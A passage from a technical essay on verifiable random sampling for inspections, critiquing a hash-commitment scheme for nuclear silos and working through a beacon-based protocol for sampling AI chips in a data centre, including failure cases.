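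5. The state reveals lines 142 and 138, which name silos E-15 and D-96. Anyone can hash the two lines and compare the results with the published list.
6. The last bit of the beacon's number decides between them. An even number selects the lower line, so the choice is D-96.
7. On 18 June the state opens D-96 and shows that it is empty.

For the last step, the state could leave the silo's cover open until commercial satellites have photographed it. A satellite may not see to the bottom, but a state is unlikely to leave a real missile and its warheads exposed to the weather. Alternatively, a crew could film the opening live, starting from a place viewers recognise, with a radio broadcast playing in the background to prove the time. The crew would also leave a painted pattern beside the silo for satellites to find later.

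#### The one-day gap

The gap between steps 4 and 7 gives the crew time to prepare, but it must be too short for anyone to remove a missile. According to Patton and Podvig, removing the front section with the warheads takes at least several hours, and lifting out the missile takes several more. They conclude that a one-day gap guarantees the state can't empty the silo in time.

Their figures don't support a guarantee. If each job took six hours, a crew standing by could finish in 12 hours. The example also sets a date for the demonstration but no time, and 18 June ended 28½ hours after the pulse. Opening the silo within about six hours of the pulse would be safer. If the crew needs longer, satellite pictures of D-96 taken between the pulse and the opening would help.

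#### Short hashes

The appendix describes SHA-256 as producing 32 bits. It produces 32 bytes, or 64 characters, and the state needs to publish all of them.

The weakness described earlier lets the state choose the contents of a selected line after the pulse. The search for a matching salt succeeds for about nine silos in ten and is fast. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that an Nvidia RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, computed 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes a second. At that rate, it could try all ten billion salts in less than half a second.

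Without full hashes, a state could therefore fill its list with nonsense, load about 255 silos and keep 45 empty. It could then "reveal" two of the empty silos at each demonstration for ten years without repeating one.

#### Short salts

Full hashes with ten-digit salts would expose the list to the guessing attack described earlier. At the speeds Tom's Hardware reports, the RTX 5090 can try all 3 × 10¹² combinations of name and salt in less than two minutes, and an Nvidia H200 AI chip can do so in a little over three. An outsider can compare each result with all 200 published hashes at once, so a single search finds every empty silo, and therefore every silo that may hold a missile.

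Doubling the salt to 20 digits would keep one graphics card busy for about 34,000 years. But a government with a million cards could finish in under two weeks, so the 32-byte salts suggested earlier are safer.

#### Repeated silos

Patton and Podvig argue that a state could not easily keep 150 missiles in its silos while claiming to have 100. It would have to remove 50 before each demonstration and put them back afterwards, and somebody would probably notice 100 such operations every six months.

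This assumes that the list names 200 different silos. A state with 150 missiles has 150 empty silos, and it can fill the other 50 lines by naming 50 of those silos twice. Every line then names an empty silo, so the state never has to move a missile. The only risk is that the two revealed lines name the same silo. Fifty pairs of lines do, and the beacon can select each pair in either order, so the chance is 100 in 40,000, or 0.25%. Patton and Podvig acknowledge in a footnote that this chance is small. The beacon is twice as likely to select the same line both times, which leaves no second silo to compare, and the procedure doesn't specify what happens next.

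| Missiles in silos | How the state fills 200 lines | Chance of exposure at one demonstration | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Names 50 of its 150 empty silos twice | 0.25% | 5% |
| 200 | Names each of its 100 empty silos twice | 0.5% | 10% |
| 250 | Names each of its 50 empty silos four times | 1.5% | 26% |

The last column assumes that the state makes a new list each time, as the procedure allows. If it had to keep the same list for ten years, the 40 revealed lines would expose the 150-missile cheat about 80% of the time, but the state could not move missiles between silos. Those lines would also disclose up to 40 empty silos, twice the number that Patton and Podvig give.

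#### One entry for every silo

The fix is to commit to all 300 silos instead of only the empty ones. The entries follow the order of the public list, and each states whether its silo is empty or loaded. A silo can't appear twice because its entry number is its position on the list. Philippe and colleagues' declaration of North Korean sites also has one entry for each place.

A state with 150 missiles that wants to show 200 entries marked "empty" now has to lie about 50 loaded silos. If each demonstration uses a random silo marked "empty", there is a 25% chance that it holds a missile. Over 20 demonstrations, the chance that every chosen silo is actually empty is about 0.3%.

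The drawback is that a random draw from all 300 entries sometimes selects a loaded silo. The state would have to reveal that entry before moving on to the next, and over ten years it would reveal about ten loaded silos. It would also have to prove that at least 200 entries are marked "empty".

Zero-knowledge proofs could deal with both problems. NIST's method for selecting officials by secret risk scores would work here if every empty silo had a score of 1/200 and every loaded one had a score of zero. The state would prove that the scores add up to 1, which fixes the number of empty silos at 200. It would then prove that the beacon's number selects D-96, without revealing anything about the other 299. These proofs are much harder to explain to the public than a list of hashes, and a state that doesn't mind revealing a few loaded silos could do without them.

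#### The beacon in the example

Patton and Podvig chose the Chilean beacon for its neutrality. Gómez and colleagues, who run the beacon, say it mixes the output of its own quantum device with details of Chile's latest earthquake above magnitude 2.5, about five seconds of university radio and the latest Ethereum block.

The web request in the example has two problems. It returns the first pulse at or after 19:30, so if the beacon skipped that minute, observers would receive the next pulse without warning. Dishonest beacon staff could therefore skip a pulse to get a second draw. The request also goes to a version labelled "beta". In the draft standard by Kelsey and colleagues, that label means pulses may contain errors and may not meet the usual timing guarantees. The state should name one exact pulse from a finished service and say in advance what happens if that pulse is missing.

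The procedure also needs a deadline for the list. Patton and Podvig let the state issue a new list as often as it likes, as long as the list is accurate on the day of the demonstration. If the state could still publish a valid list at 19:31, it could put two empty silos on lines 142 and 138 and load all the others. An independent archive should therefore hold the final list before the pulse appears.

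### Sixty chips from 100,000

Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chip slots, all full, and inspectors will examine 60 chips. The draw below uses full hashes, long salts, an exact list deadline and one entry per slot.

Before the first inspection, the two sides agree on a floor plan that numbers the slots from 1 to 100,000. The operator then writes one entry for each slot, containing the slot's number, the hash of the manufacturer's certificate for the chip, and a salted hash of the chip's usage records.

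A list sorted by chip identifier would work well with a sample of 771, but less well with only 60. An operator could leave out 1,000 chips, repeat the 1,000 highest identifiers in order at the end of the list, and probably escape notice. If the list instead had one entry per slot, the same trick would leave 1,000 slots holding chips that didn't match their entries. The inspectors would have about a 45% chance of visiting at least one of those slots, the same as their chance of reaching a 1,000-chip run on an honest list.

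#### The tree

The operator adds a 32-byte salt to each entry and hashes the result. A Merkle tree with 17 levels has room for 2¹⁷, or 131,072, entries, so the last 31,072 places hold a fixed marker meaning "unused".

Before hashing, the operator puts a zero byte in front of each entry and a one byte in front of each joined pair of hashes. Without these bytes, a cheat could present a joined pair from inside the tree as an entry. The rule, described on the programming documentation site Docs.rs, comes from a system of public logs that lets anyone audit the certificates that identify websites, as well as the logs themselves. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies the current version of that system.

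#### Who publishes what

The operator also picks a secret random 32-byte string, *a*, and the inspector picks another, *b*. These strings prevent anyone from predicting the selection while the list is still open, even someone with accomplices at both public sources of random numbers.

All times in the table are universal time.

| Time | Who | What they publish or do |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks earlier | Both sides | Publish the rule, the program and a practice list with the correct answers |
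| Monday, by 18:00 | Operator | Publishes the signed top value of the tree, the number of entries and a commitment to *a* |
| Monday, by 18:00 | Inspector | Publishes a commitment to *b* |
| Tuesday, 09:00 | Five teams | Enter the hall |
| By 09:15 | Operator | Opens *a* |
| By 09:20 | Inspector | Opens *b* |
| 09:25 | Team leader | Names 09:30 for the first batch |
| 09:30 | NIST | Publishes its pulse |
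| Just after 09:31 | drand | Publishes the next quicknet round |
| 09:32 | Both sides | Publish the first seed and ten positions |
| By 09:40 | Operator | Opens the ten entries, with their salts and proofs |
| About once an hour | Everyone | Repeats the steps from naming a time to opening the entries, for five more batches |
| Friday | Both sides | Publish the results and the full record |

Both sides commit to new strings every Monday, along with the operator's weekly list, so the inspector's commitment doesn't announce a visit.

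The published rule should leave nothing to interpret later. Kelsey and colleagues recommend a statement that includes the program's hash and lists every supporting file with its name, size and hash. For this draw, the files would include the floor plan and the practice list.

#### The seed

For batch *k*, both sides compute

*Z*ₖ = SHA-256(*S* ‖ *k* ‖ *a* ‖ *b* ‖ *N*ₖ ‖ *Q*ₖ).

- *S* is the 32-byte hash of the published rule together with the signed list statement.
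- *k* is the batch number, from 1 to 6, in one byte.
- *a* and *b* are the two sides' strings.
- *N*ₖ is the 64-byte output of the NIST pulse at the named minute.
- *Q*ₖ is the 32-byte number from the first quicknet round that appears more than a minute later.

The input is always 193 bytes long. Each part has a fixed length, so the boundaries between parts are unambiguous.

The selection program described earlier then turns *Z*ₖ into slot numbers, skipping any slot that came up in an earlier batch.

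#### The first batch

SHA-256 is impractical to compute by hand, so the positions below are illustrative. They come from a pulse that NIST published at 16:07 on 26 December 2018, which Kelsey and colleagues print in full. Its 512 bits split into 16 numbers of 32 bits each, which the table uses in place of the longer hashes that the program would produce.

| Part of the pulse | As an ordinary number | Remainder | Slot |
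|---|---|---|---|
| 0A8863E0 | 176,710,624 | 10,624 | 10,625 |
| 3E200F69 | 1,042,288,489 | 88,489 | 88,490 |
| 4CBA50F0 | 1,287,278,832 | 78,832 | 78,833 |
| F9A009B0 | 4,188,015,024 | 15,024 | 15,025 |
| 78555FE6 | 2,018,861,030 | 61,030 | 61,031 |

The remainder after dividing by 100,000 is the number's last five digits, so readers can check the last two columns by eye. The next five slots are 13,123, 69,814, 46,260, 36,632 and 17,528, which complete the batch. The eleventh, 5,756, is the first reserve. A program that read the bytes of the first part in reverse order would select slot 19,275 instead of 10,625, and the practice list should reveal such a mistake before the visit.

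#### Proving one entry

For slot 10,625, the operator reveals the entry, its salt and 17 hashes from the tree. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total 544 bytes, so the proofs for all 60 chips take up 32,640 bytes.

Numbering in the tree starts at 0, so slot 10,625 is entry 10,624, or 00010100110000000 in binary. An observer hashes the entry and then reads the binary digits from right to left. For a 0, the observer puts the hash computed so far on the left and the next supplied hash on the right; for a 1, the order is reversed. The last digit is 0, so the first step joins the hash for slot 10,625 to the hash for slot 10,626. After 17 steps the observer should have the top value that the operator published on Monday. If the operator tried to pass off this entry as the one for another slot, the digits would differ and the final hash would not match.

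#### A checklist for an outside observer

Voters in Orange County, California, can already repeat a draw like this. Members of the public help roll the dice for the county's ballot audits, and the Orange County Registrar of Voters' *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* publishes the resulting seed and names the program that uses it to select the sample. To repeat the chip draw, an observer would need a laptop, the public archive and the following list.

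1. Check the archive's time stamps. The rule, the program, the list statement and both commitments must have arrived by 18:00 on Monday.
2. Confirm that the operator signed only one list for this draw.
3. Run the program on the practice list and compare the answers. If possible, do the same with a program that somebody else wrote from the published rule.
4. Hash the opened strings, with their salts and the two sides' names, and compare the results with the commitments.
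5. Confirm that the team leader named each minute before the pulse appeared.
6. Check each NIST pulse's time, signature and link to the previous pulse. Hash every field exactly as NIST published it. The 2018 pulse, for instance, has "Version 2.0" in a field that should say "2.0", and anyone who corrects it will get the wrong hash.
7. Check that each quicknet round is the first one that the rule allows, and check its signature.
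8. Compute the six seeds and all the positions, including repeats and reserves.
9. Follow each opened entry up to the top value, and check that its salt has 32 bytes and its slot number matches the position drawn.
10. Look for any chip identifier that appears in more than one opened entry.
11. Find a result for every selected slot, signed by both sides, and compare the time of examination with the time of the draw.
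12. Match every exception to a sentence in the published rule.

The observer can check items 1 to 10 from the published files alone. Item 11 has to rest on the signatures, because the observer can't see which chip a team examined. Two signatures are reasonable evidence as long as the operator and the inspector are not colluding.

### When something goes wrong

#### A missing chip

In the first batch, a team walks to slot 78,833 and finds it empty. The operator says the chip failed overnight and a technician removed it without logging the repair.

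The team records a failed check and examines the chip in slot 5,756, the first reserve. The excuse is possible but unlikely. At the failure rate used earlier, about 1.2 of the 100,000 chips would break in a day, so the chance that one of the 60 selected chips had broken since Monday evening is about 1 in 1,400. The operator should still have the broken chip, and the inspectors can ask to see it.

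If the operator can't produce the chip, the inspectors need to know how many others are missing. The sample allows only a rough estimate. One missing chip in 60 is consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with about 40 to 8,900 missing chips in the whole data centre.

A full count is the natural next step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using unique identifiers to confirm that the right chips are present, and a count to check that none are missing. It also suggests comparing the data centre's power use with what the declared chips should need, which could reveal undeclared chips.

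Inspectors would need a record of the chip's past to find out where it went. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes checking the locations and owners of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction. For chips already in use, inspectors would have to reconstruct those records, which may not always be possible.

If the slot holds a chip with the wrong key, the team follows the same steps. It also keeps that chip, since the operator may have listed one chip in two places to hide another.

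#### A silent beacon

For the third batch, the team leader names 11:30, but NIST publishes no pulse. The archive has no signed pulse by 11:30:45, so the word "missing", padded with zeros to 64 bytes, replaces *N*₃. The quicknet round appears just after 11:31, and the draw continues about as quickly as before. A NIST pulse that appears at 11:32 doesn't count, even if its signature is correct.

A drand failure is harder to handle. The teams wait in the hall, and nobody can compute the third batch unless enough drand members have secretly worked out the number. If drand stays down all afternoon, the inspectors leave having examined only 20 chips. A sample of 20 would miss a run that used 1,000 chips about 82% of the time, compared with 55% for the full 60. The operator would therefore gain if the visit ended there.

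The inspectors still have to examine the other 40, so they return unannounced on another day. When drand recovers, the missed round will select the same ten chips it would have selected on Tuesday, but the operator can compute the selection before the inspectors return. Replacing the missed round with a new one would let dishonest drand members reject a batch. The inspectors therefore examine those ten chips and ten newly drawn ones, then continue with the fourth batch. The extra work takes the five teams about an hour.

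#### An operator that refuses to open its value

The operator should have opened *a* by 09:15, but it reports that the string is in a safe and that the manager with the key is ill.

The draw goes ahead with thirty-two zero bytes in place of *a* in all six seeds. The parties record the refusal as a violation, with whatever penalty the agreement sets. Refusing did not help the operator, because neither the NIST pulse nor the quicknet round existed when it refused. It also had to refuse before the inspector opened *b*, so even accomplices at NIST and drand could not have told it which result it would avoid.

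The order matters because an operator that opened *a* last could choose between two selections, as in the earlier joint draw. With one choice covering all 60 chips, its chance of hiding a 1,000-chip run would rise from 55% to about 80%. *Random Beacons*, a summary of such protocols, counts each refusal as one bit of influence. This draw doesn't need secret sharing to recover a missing string, because the seed is unpredictable without *a*.

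An inspector that fails to open *b* gets the same treatment. If both sides fail, the draw depends on NIST and drand alone.

The operator could also open *a* on time and then refuse to open the entry for a selected slot, perhaps claiming to have lost the salt. The inspectors know from the floor plan where the slot is, so they examine the chip anyway. But without the entry they can't tell whether it is the chip the operator listed, or whether its usage records have changed since Monday. The refusal therefore counts as a failed check, and no reserve can cancel it. If the rule excused even one unopened entry, the operator could refuse to open the entry for a chip from the forbidden run, and the operator's chance of escaping detection would rise from 55% to 88%.
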